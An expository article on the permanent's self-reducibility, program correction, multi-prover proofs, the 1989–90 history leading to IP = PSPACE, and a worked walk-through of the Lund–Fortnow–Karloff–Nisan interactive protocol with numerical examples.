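# From the Permanent's Self-Reducibility to Interactive Proofs and IP = PSPACE

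## What are the permanent, interactive proofs and low-degree polynomials?

An interactive proof is a conversation in which a powerful prover tries to convince a weak verifier that a mathematical statement is true. The prover may lie. The verifier has little time, but it can choose its questions at random. Interactive proofs belong to computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. Lund, Fortnow and colleagues (1992) recall in *Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems* that, before 1989, theorists generally believed such conversations could establish little more than a short written proof can. Work on the permanent, an old function of matrices, overturned that belief. Within weeks it led to interactive proofs for every problem that a computer can solve in a moderate amount of memory, a theorem written as IP = PSPACE. By 1992 the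 same methods had produced the PCP theorem, which concerns written proofs that a reader can check by looking at a few random places. AI safety researchers now cite these theorems when they propose that a human could supervise AI systems by judging a debate between two of them.

### The permanent and the determinant

The permanent takes a square grid of numbers, a matrix, and returns a single number. Pick one entry from each row so that no two picks share a column, multiply the picks together, then add up the products over every possible way of picking. For an n×n matrix A whose entry in row i and column j is a(i,j), the formula is

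perm(A) = Σ a(1,σ(1)) · a(2,σ(2)) · … · a(n,σ(n)),

where the sum runs over all permutations σ of the numbers 1 to n. Take the 2×2 matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4). There are two ways to pick, so the permanent is 1·4 + 2·3 = 10. The determinant, which every course in linear algebra teaches, adds up the same products but gives half of them a minus sign: 1·4 − 2·3 = −2. According to *Valiant's Permanent Contributions* (2011), Augustin-Louis Cauchy introduced the permanent in 1812, while he was developing the determinant.

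When every entry is 0 or 1, the permanent can be read as the number of ways to assign workers to jobs. Each row is a worker, each column is a job, and an entry is 1 if that worker can do that job. Each way of giving every worker a different job that he can do adds 1 to the permanent, and every other assignment adds 0. For example, if two workers can each do either of two jobs, the matrix is a 2×2 matrix of ones. Its permanent is 2 because there are two possible assignments, while its determinant is 0.

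Without the determinant's minus signs, the permanent takes far more work to compute by any known method. Adding one row of a matrix to another leaves the determinant unchanged, but Valiant (1979) notes in *The Complexity of Computing the Permanent* that the permanent grows by the permanent of a matrix with two equal rows. In the example, adding the first row to the second gives the rows (1, 2) and (4, 6). The determinant is still 6 − 8 = −2, but the permanent has gone from 10 to 14, and the extra 4 is the permanent of the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (1, 2). For determinants that extra term is always zero. One can therefore compute the determinant by adding multiples of rows to one another until every entry below the diagonal is zero, then multiplying the diagonal entries. This takes about n³ steps, or a million for a 100×100 matrix. Nobody has found such a shortcut for the permanent. The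 best exact formulas that *Valiant's Permanent Contributions* lists, by Herbert Ryser and David Glynn, take about n·2ⁿ steps, which is more than 10³² for a 100×100 matrix.

### Classes of problems, from NP to NEXP

Complexity theorists describe how hard the permanent is by comparing it with classes of problems. They count an algorithm as fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps is at most some fixed power of the input's length. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that have such an algorithm. Five harder classes also matter here. Three of the examples below involve graphs, which are sets of points (vertices) with lines (edges) joining some of them. A 3-coloring of a graph gives each vertex one of three colors so that no edge joins two vertices of the same color.

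| Class | What belongs to it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| NP | yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that a polynomial-time machine can check | Does this graph have a 3-coloring? |
| coNP | yes-or-no problems in which every "no" has such a proof | Does this graph have no 3-coloring? |
| #P | problems of counting the solutions that a polynomial-time check accepts | How many 3-colorings does this graph have? |
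| PSPACE | problems that a machine can solve in polynomial memory, however long it takes | Which player can force a win from this position, in a game on an n×n board that ends after polynomially many moves? |
| NEXP | as NP, except that the proof and the time for checking it may be exponentially long | Does this statement have a formal proof of at most N symbols, where N is in ordinary decimal notation? |

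The last example has such high complexity because decimal notation is compact. A thirty-digit number N fits on one line of the input but allows a proof too long for anyone to write down.

Neither NP nor coNP is known to contain the other, but PSPACE contains both. A machine with polynomial memory can try every coloring of a graph in turn, reusing the same memory for each. It can also keep a running total, so it can do the counting that #P requires. As Aaronson (2017) explains in his survey *P =? NP*, a machine with m bits of memory has at most 2ᵐ different states, so after 2ᵐ steps it has either stopped or entered an infinite loop. Any problem that can be solved with polynomial memory can therefore be solved in exponential time, so NEXP contains PSPACE.

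Proving that any of these classes differ is much harder. It is only conjectured that P differs from NP and that NP differs from coNP. In Aaronson's account, nobody had proved that any of the inclusions from P up to PSPACE is strict. Quanta Magazine's 2018 guide to the classes lists "Is PSPACE different from P?" as what researchers want to know about PSPACE. Arora and Barak (2007) note in their textbook *Computational Complexity* that whether NEXP is larger than PSPACE is also open, though most theorists expect it to be. One of the few proven separations is between P and EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time. The theorems about interactive proofs do not depend on any of these conjectures, but the conjectures affect how surprising the theorems are, because if P equaled PSPACE, a verifier could answer every PSPACE question without a prover.

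The polynomial hierarchy lies between NP and PSPACE. A problem in NP has the form "is there a string x that passes this test?", and a problem in coNP has the form "do all strings x pass it?". The hierarchy also includes questions that alternate between the two, such as "is there an x such that for every y there is a z that passes?". Each alternation is like a turn in a game. A problem in the hierarchy has the same number of turns for every input, while in PSPACE the number may grow with the input.

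Valiant proved in 1979 that computing the permanent of matrices of zeros and ones is #P-complete, meaning that the problem is in #P and a fast method for it would give a fast method for every other counting problem in #P. His proof turns a logical formula into a matrix with entries between −1 and 3 whose permanent is 4ᵗ·s, where s is the number of ways to make the formula true. Since t can be computed from the formula's length, dividing the permanent by 4ᵗ gives s. The proof then replaces this matrix with matrices of zeros and ones. The result surprised people because the related yes-or-no problem is easy. A fast algorithm can tell whether there is a way to give every worker a job, but counting the ways is as hard as counting the 3-colorings of a graph.

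Seinosuke Toda showed in 1989 (journal version 1991) that a polynomial-time machine that can get the answer to any #P problem in one step can decide every problem in the polynomial hierarchy. *A Simple Proof of Toda's Theorem* (Fortnow, 2009) divides the argument into two parts. The first adds random conditions to a formula until, with fair probability, exactly one solution remains, so the question "is the number of solutions odd?" can replace "are there any?". The second uses one exact count, which gives the number of random choices for which the answer was "odd". Together with Valiant's theorem, this means that any question in the hierarchy, however its "for all" and "there is" alternate, can be answered by computing the permanents of some matrices of zeros and ones.

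### Interactive proofs

A proof in the sense of NP is a document. To prove that a graph has a 3-coloring, the prover sends the coloring, and the verifier checks that the two ends of each edge have different colors. A graph may have no 3-coloring for an obvious reason, such as containing four vertices that are all joined to one another, but in general there is no such reason. A graph with 100 vertices has 3¹⁰⁰ candidate colorings, about 5×10⁴⁷, and nobody knows a general way to prove in a short document that they all fail. If NP differs from coNP, no method works for every graph.

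Interaction helps only if the verifier's questions are unpredictable. Arora and Barak show that if the verifier tosses no coins, the prover can predict every question and write out the whole conversation in advance, and the transcript is then an ordinary NP proof. The verifier must also accept a small risk of error. If it could never accept a false statement, the transcript of any successful conversation, together with the coin tosses, would again be an NP proof.

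The definition of an interactive proof allows for both. A yes-or-no problem has an interactive proof if there is a polynomial-time verifier with coins such that

- when the true answer is "yes", some prover leads the verifier to accept with probability at least 2/3 (completeness);
- when the true answer is "no", no prover whatever leads the verifier to accept with probability above 1/3 (soundness).

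IP is the class of all problems that have an interactive proof. The soundness error is the probability that a lying prover succeeds, here at most 1/3, taken only over the verifier's coin tosses. The definition doesn't limit the prover's computing power or assume it is honest, so the soundness condition must hold against every strategy for lying.

In an example from Arora and Barak, the prover claims that two graphs are *not* isomorphic, meaning that no relabeling of one graph's vertices produces the other. The verifier secretly picks one of the graphs by a coin toss, shuffles its labels at random, and asks the prover which graph the shuffled copy came from. If the graphs are not isomorphic, a prover with unlimited computing power can always tell. If they are isomorphic, the shuffled copy doesn't reveal the result of the coin toss, so the prover can only guess. One round leaves a soundness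 error of 1/2, which is too high for the definition, but two rounds reduce it to 1/4 and ten to 1/1024. Nobody knows a short written proof that works for every pair of non-isomorphic graphs.

Here an honest prover never fails, so the verifier can reject at the first wrong answer, and the error shrinks by the same factor with every repetition. If each run has an error of 1/3, twenty runs reduce it to less than one in three billion. When an honest prover may also fail sometimes, the verifier runs the protocol m times and takes the majority result. With thresholds of 2/3 and 1/3, three runs reduce the error only from 1/3 to 7/27, about 26 percent. But by a standard bound on sums of independent events, the error after m runs is at most e^(−m/18), so 500 runs push it below one in a trillion. The thresholds 2/3 and 1/3 are therefore a convention, and any fixed gap between the two would define the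 same class.

Shuffling labels does not settle whether a graph has a 3-coloring, but Valiant's theorem suggests another approach. A graph has no 3-coloring when its number of 3-colorings is zero. That number is a #P count, so the theorem lets us restate this as a claim about permanents. The verifier cannot compute these permanents itself, but it can use polynomials to check their claimed values.

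### Polynomials modulo a prime

These protocols do arithmetic modulo a prime p, which means they use only the numbers 0 to p − 1 and replace every result with its remainder after division by p. Modulo 101, for instance, 60 + 70 is 29, because 130 leaves remainder 29. Division also works. Dividing by 2 is the same as multiplying by 51, because 2·51 = 102 leaves remainder 1. This system is called a finite field. It keeps the numbers short and lets the verifier pick a number with every value equally likely, which is impossible among all the integers. If p is larger than any value the true answer can take, reducing modulo p loses no information.

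A polynomial of degree d in one variable is an expression such as 2x² + 88x + 31, where d is the highest power of x (here 2). The later protocols rely on the fact that two different polynomials of degree at most d agree on at most d points. Their difference is a nonzero polynomial of degree at most d, and they agree exactly where it equals zero. Each such point a lets us divide out a factor (x − a), which lowers the degree by one, so there are at most d such points. This argument requires the modulus to be prime. Modulo 8, for example, x² − 1 has degree 2 but equals zero at the four points 1, 3, 5 and 7.

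The polynomials f(x) = x² + 1 and g(x) = 2x² + 88x + 31, both modulo 101, agree at x = 3, where both equal 10, and at x = 10, where both equal 0. They differ at the other 99 points; at x = 50, for example, f gives 77 and g gives 38. Suppose a prover sends g and claims it is f, and the verifier can find the value of f at one point of its choice. If the verifier picks the point at random, it misses the lie with probability 2/101, just under 2 percent. With a prime near one million in place of 101, the probability falls to about two in a million.

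An arbitrary list of 101 values would give no such protection, since a liar could alter just one entry and a single random check would catch the change with probability only 1 in 101. A false polynomial of low degree, however, must differ from the true one at most points. Lund and colleagues call the degree in their own setting "minuscule" compared with the prime, so one random check is very likely to expose a false polynomial. Because two different polynomials of degree at most d cannot agree at d + 1 points, d + 1 values also determine such a polynomial completely.

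The permanent is itself a polynomial of low degree. Each product in its formula has n factors, one from each row, so if the entries of an n×n matrix have the form a + bx, the permanent is a polynomial in x of degree at most n, even though it is a sum of n! products. Adding x to the two diagonal entries of the earlier example gives the rows (1 + x, 2) and (3, 4 + x). The permanent is then (1 + x)(4 + x) + 6 = x² + 5x + 10, which equals the original 10 at x = 0.

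### Oracles and relativization

An oracle is a black box that a machine can query. The machine receives each answer in one step and cannot see how it was produced. The machine in Toda's theorem, for example, has an oracle for #P, so it can obtain any #P count in one step. An oracle can also be an arbitrary table of answers that need not follow any rule. Theorists write P^A for the problems that polynomial-time machines can solve with an oracle A, and NP^A for the corresponding version of NP. In an interactive proof with an oracle, both the prover and the verifier may query it.

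A theorem relativizes if it stays true when every party has access to the same oracle, whatever the oracle is. *Affine Relativization* gives the intuition that the statement's truth does not depend on whether "computer" means an ordinary machine or one with an arbitrary oracle attached. Many theorems relativize because their proofs only let one machine imitate another step by step. If the second machine consults an oracle, the first can consult it too, so the imitation still works. The proof that P differs from EXP is of this kind, and Fortnow builds the first half of Toda's theorem from results whose proofs all work with any oracle.

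Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay showed in 1975 how much this restricts a proof by finding one oracle for which P and NP coincide and another for which they differ. Aaronson sketches both. The first oracle solves the hardest problems in PSPACE. With it, P and NP machines can each solve exactly the problems in PSPACE, so the two classes become equal. The second oracle is a long string of random bits, and the problem is to decide whether its first 2ⁿ bits contain n ones in a row. A prover can point to the place, and n queries confirm it, so the problem is in NP relative to this oracle. A machine without a prover must search through exponentially many bits. Any proof that settles whether P equals NP must therefore use some property of real computation that fails for at least one of these oracles.

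## How did correcting faulty programs lead to a proof for the permanent?

The first step towards an interactive proof for the permanent came from work on faulty programs. Suppose a program computes the permanent correctly for most matrices, but nobody knows where it fails. In a 1989 manuscript, *New Directions in Testing*, Richard Lipton pointed out that such a program can still be used to compute the permanent of any matrix, including those it gets wrong. His method runs the program on several random matrices instead of the matrix itself and calculates the answer from the outputs.

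### Correcting a program along a random line

The arithmetic is modulo a prime p larger than n + 1. To find the permanent of an n×n matrix A, choose every entry of a second matrix B at random from 0 to p − 1, and let

f(x) = perm(A + xB).

Every entry of A + xB has the form a + bx, so f is a polynomial of degree at most n, and f(0) is perm(A). Ask the program for f(1), f(2), …, f(n + 1). These n + 1 values determine f, and they give its value at 0 by the formula

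perm(A) = Σ (−1)^(i+1) · C(n+1, i) · perm(A + iB),

where i runs from 1 to n + 1 and C(n+1, i) is the number of ways to choose i things out of n + 1. For a 2×2 matrix the right-hand side is 3·f(1) − 3·f(2) + f(3).

Let A be the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), whose permanent is 10, and work modulo 101. If B happens to have rows (17, 60) and (45, 8), then A + B has rows (18, 62) and (48, 12). Its permanent is 3192, which leaves remainder 61. The permanents of A + 2B and A + 3B are 27 and 9. The formula gives 3·61 − 3·27 + 9 = 111, which is 10 modulo 101. A single wrong reply would make the result wrong. For example, if the program returned 28 for A + 2B, the formula would give 7.

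But wrong replies are rare, because each question is a uniformly random matrix. Multiplying by a nonzero i only rearranges the numbers modulo p, so iB is as random as B, and adding A doesn't change that. The chance that at least one of the n + 1 replies is wrong is at most the sum of their separate chances, even though the questions lie on one line and so are not independent. If the program fails on at most one matrix in n², this sum is at most (n + 1)/n², or about 1 percent for n = 100. Babai notes in *E-mail and the unexpected power of interaction* that a majority vote over repeated runs, each with a fresh B, makes the error shrink exponentially.

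A method that computes a function at any given input from its values at individually random inputs is called a random self-reduction. In *On the Random-Self-Reducibility of Complete Sets*, Feigenbaum and Fortnow conclude from this that the permanent is as hard on average as in the worst case. By Valiant's theorem, a fast program that was right for most matrices would then yield a fast randomized algorithm for every counting problem in #P. The hardest problems in NP probably lack this property. Feigenbaum and Fortnow proved that none of them has a random self-reduction that chooses all its inputs in advance, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses to its third level, meaning that three turns would be enough to express every problem in it.

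### Hiding a question from the machine that answers it

Lipton's construction came from cryptography. Donald Beaver and Joan Feigenbaum were studying a weak computer that holds a private input x of n bits and wants to learn f(x) from powerful helpers, without any helper learning more about x than its length. Feigenbaum had already shown, with Martín Abadi and Joe Kilian, that one helper is not enough if f is at least as hard as every problem in NP, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. Ronald Rivest asked whether several helpers would be enough if they could not communicate with each other. Beaver and Feigenbaum showed that n + 1 such helpers are enough for every function.

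Their method replaces f with a polynomial g that agrees with f when every variable is 0 or 1 but is also defined for other numbers. For the function "x or y", g is x + y − xy. The weak computer draws a line through its private input in a random direction and sends each helper one other point on that line. Each helper receives only a uniformly random point, but the n + 1 replies determine g on the whole line, including at the private input.

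According to Feigenbaum and Fortnow, Beaver and Feigenbaum described this in terms of arithmetic circuits, and Lipton was the first to state it for polynomials. He also pointed out that the permanent is already a polynomial of low degree. For a general function f, the helpers have to compute g, which may be much harder than f. The permanent needs no such replacement, so a program for it can answer all the questions itself.

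### What the correction leaves unproved

The formula does not check whether the program is correct. Suppose a program adds 1 to every permanent. In the example it would return 62, 28 and 10, and the formula would give 11. Querying extra points on the line would not expose the fault, because f(x) + 1 is also a polynomial of degree at most n. A program that computed determinants by mistake would also look consistent on every line, since the determinant has low degree.

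Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld dealt with this by pairing a corrector with a tester. The tester gathers evidence that the program is right on most inputs, and the corrector then makes it reliable on each input. In *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs*, Warmbrand (2003) explains that the user can choose the confidence level for both. Lipton's line method is a corrector for the permanent, so it also needs a tester.

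Even a passed test gives little assurance when the other party is a prover. Unlike a program that gives a fixed reply to each question, a prover remembers what the verifier has already asked, so it can behave well during the test and badly afterwards. It may answer truthfully while the questions look unrelated, then start lying once it sees two matrices on a common line with A. It can then pick any false value for perm(A), choose a polynomial h of degree at most n with h(0) equal to that value, and reply with h(2), h(3) and so on. If it answered the first question truthfully, it only has to choose h to fit that answer too. The replies look exactly like those an honest prover would give if perm(A) had the false value.

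### Expansion along a row

The missing standard of truth comes from a second property of the permanent. Let A₁, …, Aₙ be the matrices left after deleting the first row of A and, in turn, each of its columns. Then

perm(A) = a(1,1)·perm(A₁) + a(1,2)·perm(A₂) + … + a(1,n)·perm(Aₙ).

This is a downward self-reduction, which computes a function at one input from its values at smaller inputs. For the matrix with rows (1, 2, 3), (4, 5, 6) and (7, 8, 9), the three smaller permanents are 93, 78 and 67, so the permanent is 1·93 + 2·78 + 3·67 = 450. Someone who claims 451 must also misstate at least one of the smaller permanents, for example by giving 94 instead of 93. Repeating the expansion eventually gives 1×1 matrices, where the permanent is the single entry, so anyone can check a claim about it.

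Checking every branch of the expansion is too slow, because a 100×100 matrix leads to 100! single entries, about 10¹⁵⁸. Even a checker that never examined the same smaller matrix twice would face about 2¹⁰⁰ matrices. Following one random branch is fast but rarely catches the error, because a liar can put it in just one of the n smaller permanents, then in one of the n − 1 below that, and so on. The checker follows the error all the way down with probability 1/n!, which is less than one in three million for n = 10.

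The line, by contrast, needs only n + 1 questions, but they are all about n×n matrices, so the checker never reaches a permanent it can compute.

Together the two properties let a checker test a fixed program one matrix size at a time. The checker computes permanents of very small matrices itself. Once it has established that the program is right on most matrices of size k − 1, it can use the line to get reliable values for *all* matrices of that size. It then runs the program on random k×k matrices and compares each output with the value it gets by expanding the permanent into corrected values of size k − 1. If the program were wrong on more than a 1/k² fraction of k×k matrices, 20k² such comparisons would miss this with a probability of only about two in a billion, leaving aside the small error of the correction. A program that passes is accurate enough for correction at size k, and the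 checker moves on to k + 1. Each correction queries the program only at the size being corrected, so the total number of queries stays polynomial. At size n, one last correction gives perm(A).

The argument uses the tests at size k as evidence about the program's later replies, which works only if the program does not change between queries. A single prover can change how it answers, so it could pass every test and then lie.

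### Two provers in place of a program

Two provers who cannot communicate can replace a fixed program. Michael Ben-Or, Shafi Goldwasser, Joe Kilian and Avi Wigderson had introduced proofs with several such provers in 1988, for use in cryptography. MIP is the class of problems that have such proofs, with any number of provers. Ben-Or and his colleagues showed that two are always enough.

The verifier puts all its questions to the first prover, then puts one of them, chosen at random, to the second prover and rejects if the answers differ. Because the second prover sees only that question, its strategy amounts to a table with one fixed answer for every possible question. If the first prover always answers from that table, the verifier is in effect checking a fixed program, and the tests described above apply. If the first prover departs from the table on even one of q questions, the verifier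 has at least a 1/q chance of picking that question and rejecting.

One run therefore catches a dishonest pair with a probability of only about 1/q, so the verifier has to repeat the procedure many times. With 1,000 questions, a pair that departs from the table once in every run has a 99.9 percent chance of escaping a single run, but only about a two-in-a-billion chance of escaping 20,000. Babai, Fortnow and Lund, in *Non-Deterministic Exponential Time Has Two-Prover Interactive Protocols*, point out that the provers may confer between runs. The bound applies to each run whatever happened in earlier ones, so conferring helps them only if they can do it during a run.

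A proof with several provers came first because methods for checking programs work almost unchanged with two separated provers. Handling a single prover that adapts its answers requires a further idea.

### From November 1989 to January 1990

In April 1990, a few months after the events, Babai wrote the main history of what followed and quoted some of the e-mails. Later accounts agree with his dates but are not independent evidence for them. Fortnow's *Breaking Walls* (2009) takes its dates from Babai, and O'Donnell's *A history of the PCP Theorem* names Babai's article as a main source.

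Before November 1989, theorists had a strong reason not to attempt an interactive proof for the permanent. Lance Fortnow and Michael Sipser had constructed an oracle relative to which some coNP problem has no interactive proof, and with John Rompel they observed that, relative to the same oracle, multiple provers don't help. Any successful method would therefore have to be non-relativizing. Babai calls this an "emotional barrier". Toda's theorem, new that summer, made the permanent look even less promising, because it implied that an interactive proof for the permanent would give one for every problem in the polynomial hierarchy, including those in coNP.

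On 27 November 1989 Noam Nisan e-mailed a few colleagues a proof that the permanent has a multi-prover interactive proof. Babai writes that Lipton's correction method had "played a material role" in guiding Nisan. O'Donnell also lists as influences Beaver and Feigenbaum's work and a paper by Blum and Sampath Kannan on programs that check other programs. According to Fortnow, this was the first time anyone had proved a theorem despite a published oracle result suggesting the opposite.

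Some theorists doubted that proofs with several provers mattered much, since separating the provers seemed artificial. But Babai thought Nisan's result hinted that one prover might be enough for the permanent, because the method had overcome an oracle that Fortnow and Sipser originally built as an obstacle to single-prover proofs. Fortnow began working on this in Chicago with Howard Karloff and Carsten Lund, then a student. Fortnow remembers Lund coming in to ask why his protocol for the permanent didn't work, when it did. The group had its single-prover protocol on 11 December and mailed it to about three dozen people on 13 December. Nisan was a co-author because he had agreed to merge his now weaker result into theirs.

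In the journal version, Lund and colleagues write that "the Blum–Luby–Rubinfeld and Lipton papers inspired our result." Their protocol in turn supplied the tester that Lipton's corrector had lacked. A user can run the verifier and use the program under test as the prover. For a given matrix, this gives strong evidence either that the program's answer is right or that the program fails on some matrix. Repeating this for enough random matrices shows whether the program is right often enough for correction to work.

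The e-mail of 13 December also started a race to find out whether one prover, having been enough for the permanent, was also enough for everything in PSPACE, the known upper limit on what one prover can prove. Babai guessed that at least a dozen people were working on the question, all aware that the first announcement would end the race. Adi Shamir, in Israel, made that announcement on 26 December under the subject line "IP=PSPACE". Toda was not on any of the mailing lists.

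Meanwhile, on 28 December Jin-yi Cai announced that multiple provers could carry out the Chicago protocol, and also Shamir's, in a single round of questions. Fortnow had turned to NEXP, which he, Rompel and Sipser had earlier shown to contain every problem with a multi-prover proof. On 17 January 1990 he, Babai and Lund sent out a twenty-page manuscript proving that every problem in NEXP has such a proof, so MIP = NEXP.

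## How can a weak verifier check a claimed permanent?

The protocol that Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan mailed out in December 1989 has a single prover, which remembers every question and can adapt every answer. Like the correction of faulty programs, it relies on the permanent's expansion along a row and its low degree along a line of matrices. Lipton's method draws a line through one matrix in a random direction and queries the program for permanents at fixed points. The protocol instead draws a line through two matrices whose permanents the prover has already stated. The prover must describe the permanent along the whole line before the verifier picks a random point on it.

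The conversation starts with the claim that the permanent of an N×N matrix A of zeros and ones is s. The verifier keeps a list of claims of the form perm(B) = q, where B is a matrix and q is a number. One kind of step replaces a claim with several claims about smaller matrices, and another merges two claims into one. Eventually a single claim about a 1×1 matrix remains, which the verifier can check by looking at the matrix.

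### The protocol

The prover first picks a prime p between N! and 2N! and sends a short proof that it is prime. Bertrand's postulate guarantees that such a prime exists. The permanent of A is a sum of N! products, each 0 or 1, so it lies between 0 and N!, and the verifier only considers claims s in that range. Because p is greater than N!, a false s stays false modulo p, whichever prime the prover picks.

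All further arithmetic is modulo p. The list starts with the single claim (A, s), and the verifier repeats two steps.

- Expand. If the list holds one claim (B, q) and B is an r×r matrix, the verifier forms the matrices B₁, …, Bᵣ by deleting the first row of B and each column in turn. These are the minors of B along its first row. The verifier asks for their permanents and receives q₁, …, qᵣ. It rejects if b(1,1)·q₁ + … + b(1,r)·qᵣ differs from q. Otherwise the claims (B₁, q₁), …, (Bᵣ, qᵣ) replace (B, q).
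- Shrink. If the list holds two or more claims, the verifier takes the first two, (C, c) and (D, d), where C and D are r×r matrices. It asks for the r + 1 coefficients of f(x) = perm(C + x(D − C)), and the prover replies with a polynomial g. The verifier rejects if g(0) differs from c or g(1) differs from d. Otherwise it draws a random number a from 0 to p − 1, tells the prover what it is, and replaces the two claims with the single claim (C + a(D − C), g(a)).

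When one claim about a 1×1 matrix remains, the verifier accepts if the claimed permanent equals the entry and rejects if it does not.

The matrix C + x(D − C) equals C at x = 0 and D at x = 1. Its permanent is a polynomial in x of degree at most r, so r + 1 coefficients determine it. If s is correct, a prover that answers truthfully passes every check, so the verifier accepts with certainty.

The verifier learns about the original minors by asking about the merged matrix, which is usually not one of them. The merged matrix's entries can be any numbers modulo p, even though A contains only zeros and ones. Beame and Lowd (2004), in *IP, PH, and PSPACE*, stress that the random points must be able to lie outside the range used to number the original minors.

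### A false claim followed to the end

Let A be the matrix with rows (1, 2, 0), (0, 1, 3) and (2, 1, 1), and work modulo 101. The permanent of A is at most the product of the row sums, 3·4·4 = 48, so reducing it modulo 101 does not change it. The permanent is 16, but the prover claims it is 17.

In the Expand step, the verifier asks for the permanents of the minors. It can skip the third minor, which has coefficient 0 in the expansion. The other two are C, with rows (1, 3) and (1, 1), and D, with rows (0, 3) and (2, 1). Their permanents are 4 and 6, which give 1·4 + 2·6 = 16. Reporting these values would contradict the prover's claim of 17, so the prover reports 5 and 6 instead, which give 1·5 + 2·6 = 17.

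The verifier now holds one false claim and one true one, and it cannot tell which is which. It forms the line through C and D. The matrix at x has rows (1 − x, 3) and (1 + x, 1), so the true polynomial is

f(x) = (1 − x)·1 + 3·(1 + x) = 4 + 2x.

Sending the true polynomial f would fail the verifier's check again, because f(0) is 4 and the prover has said 5. The prover instead sends g(x) = 5 + x, which has the required values 5 and 6 at x = 0 and x = 1. The verifier draws the point 10, where g gives 5 + 10 = 15 but the true value is 4 + 20 = 24. The prover is left with one false claim, that the matrix with rows (92, 3) and (11, 1) has permanent 15. This matrix has two rows instead of three.

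In the second Expand step, the prover must claim permanents u and v for the 1×1 matrices (1) and (11), with 92u + 3v = 15 modulo 101. It can give the true value u = 1 and the false value v = 8, since 92 + 24 = 116, which leaves remainder 15. The true polynomial on the line through the two matrices is 1 + 10x, but to match its claimed values the prover has to send 1 + 7x. If the verifier draws x = 50, the last matrix is (97) and its claimed permanent is 48.

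| Stage | Rows of the matrix | Claimed permanent | True permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (1, 2, 0), (0, 1, 3), (2, 1, 1) | 17 | 16 |
| Expand | (1, 3), (1, 1) | 5 | 4 |
| | (0, 3), (2, 1) | 6 | 6 |
| Shrink at 10 | (92, 3), (11, 1) | 15 | 24 |
| Expand | (1) | 1 | 1 |
| | (11) | 8 | 11 |
| Shrink at 50 | (97) | 48 | 97 |

The verifier never computed a permanent larger than 1×1, and it rejects. (It could have compared the two 1×1 claims with their entries before merging them, but the general protocol does not bother.)

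The prover might have chosen its first polynomial better. The lie 5 + x agrees with the truth 4 + 2x only at x = 1. If the verifier had drawn 1, the merged matrix would have been D with its true permanent 6, and the false claim about C would have dropped out of the list. A quadratic can do slightly better. Any polynomial of degree at most 2 that passes the checks at 0 and 1 differs from f by

(1 − x)(1 + bx)

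for some number b. This is zero at x = 1 and, if b is not 0, also at x = −1/b. By choosing b, the prover can put the second zero at any nonzero point it likes. With b = 10 it sends 5 + 11x + 91x², which agrees with the truth at 1 and at 10, so it would have escaped when the verifier drew 10. But it would have failed at the other 99 points, and the prover must send its polynomial before it hears the number. Misstating both minors does not help either, because a nonzero quadratic never has more than 2 zeros. The best possible chance of escape at this step is 2/101. The second Shrink step involves polynomials of degree 1 and adds at most 1/101, so the prover gets away with 17 at most about 3 percent of the time.

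The limit on the degree is essential here. Modulo 101, x¹⁰⁰ equals 1 for every x except 0. The polynomial 5 + 2x − x¹⁰⁰ therefore passes the checks at 0 and 1 and agrees with the true polynomial everywhere except at 0, so a prover who sent it would escape detection with probability 100/101. The verifier prevents this by accepting only three coefficients.

### Why a false claim survives every step

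Lund and colleagues prove soundness by tracking whether the list contains at least one false claim. If s is wrong, the list starts with a false claim. The verifier accepts only if the last claim is true, so a cheating prover needs some step that leaves the list with no false claims.

An Expand step cannot replace a false claim that perm(B) = q with only true claims. The true permanents of the minors would give perm(B) instead of q, so the prover has to misstate at least one of them to pass the check.

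If both claims merged in a Shrink step are true, the false claim is elsewhere in the list and stays there. If at least one of them is false, then c differs from f(0) or d differs from f(1). The verifier has checked that g(0) = c and g(1) = d, so g and f are different polynomials. Two different polynomials of degree at most r agree on at most r points, so the new claim is true with probability at most r/p.

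This bound holds whatever happened earlier in the conversation. The prover may choose g using everything it has heard, but g is already fixed when the verifier draws a. Answering honestly for a while and then lying defeated the tests for faulty programs, but it doesn't help the prover here because no step relies on its earlier honesty.

For an N×N matrix, the verifier expands N − 1 times. The first expansion produces N claims, which take N − 1 Shrink steps to merge. The next expansion requires N − 2 steps, and so on, for a total of N(N − 1)/2. In each step, the prover has a chance of at most N/p of getting away with a false claim. Lund and colleagues add these chances to bound the total soundness error by N³/p, which is below 1/3 for N greater than 6. For smaller matrices, the verifier can compute the permanent itself. The bound is about 0.03 percent at N = 10. At N = 100, p is larger than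 100!, so the bound is below 10⁻¹⁵⁰.

The bound is loose. Merging k×k matrices involves a polynomial of degree k, and there are k such merges when the verifier includes every minor, so the sum is (1² + 2² + … + (N − 1)²)/p, or about a third of N³/p. In the 3×3 example, the sum is 5/101 with all three minors and 3/101, as found above, without the third.

The prime has to exceed N! so that the permanent modulo p determines the actual count. Soundness alone requires a much smaller prime. Beame and Lowd need only a field with more than 10N³ elements to keep the error of their version below 1/10, which for a 100×100 matrix means a prime just above ten million. But with a prime that small, the protocol would establish the permanent only modulo p, so a prover could add p to the true value without the verifier detecting it.

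### The cost, and Babai's shortcut

For a 100×100 matrix, the verifier performs 99 Expand steps and 4,950 Shrink steps. The prover sends about 340,000 numbers of up to 159 digits each, and the verifier adds, multiplies and compares them. A computer can do this quickly. The verifier also needs random numbers below p, but a fair coin produces bits and p is not a power of two, so the verifier draws strings of bits until one represents a number below p. Each attempt succeeds more than half the time. After too many failures the verifier accepts, which adds very little to the error.

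Most of the rounds are used to merge claims two at a time. Babai suggested merging all of them at once. This requires a curve through the r matrices B₁, …, Bᵣ, since they usually don't lie on a straight line. Each entry of the curve is the polynomial of degree at most r − 1 that equals the corresponding entry of B₁ at x = 1, of B₂ at x = 2, and so on. In the example, the top left entries of the three minors are 1, 0 and 0, and the polynomial (x − 2)(x − 3)/2 has these values at 1, 2 and 3. The permanent of the resulting matrix of polynomials has degree at most r(r − 1). The prover sends its coefficients, and the verifier checks its values at 1 to r against the claims, then picks a random point to replace them all with one claim.

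Beame and Lowd present the protocol in this form, and they also no longer have the prover send the minors' claimed permanents separately. The verifier evaluates the polynomial at x = 1, …, r to get these values and puts them into the row expansion. Each matrix size then takes one message from the prover and one random number from the verifier. The error at size i is at most i(i − 1)/p, and these bounds add up to (N³ − N)/(3p). For N = 100, the conversation has 99 rounds instead of about 5,000. Each message is much longer, though, so the prover still sends over 333,000 numbers and the shortcut saves very little communication.

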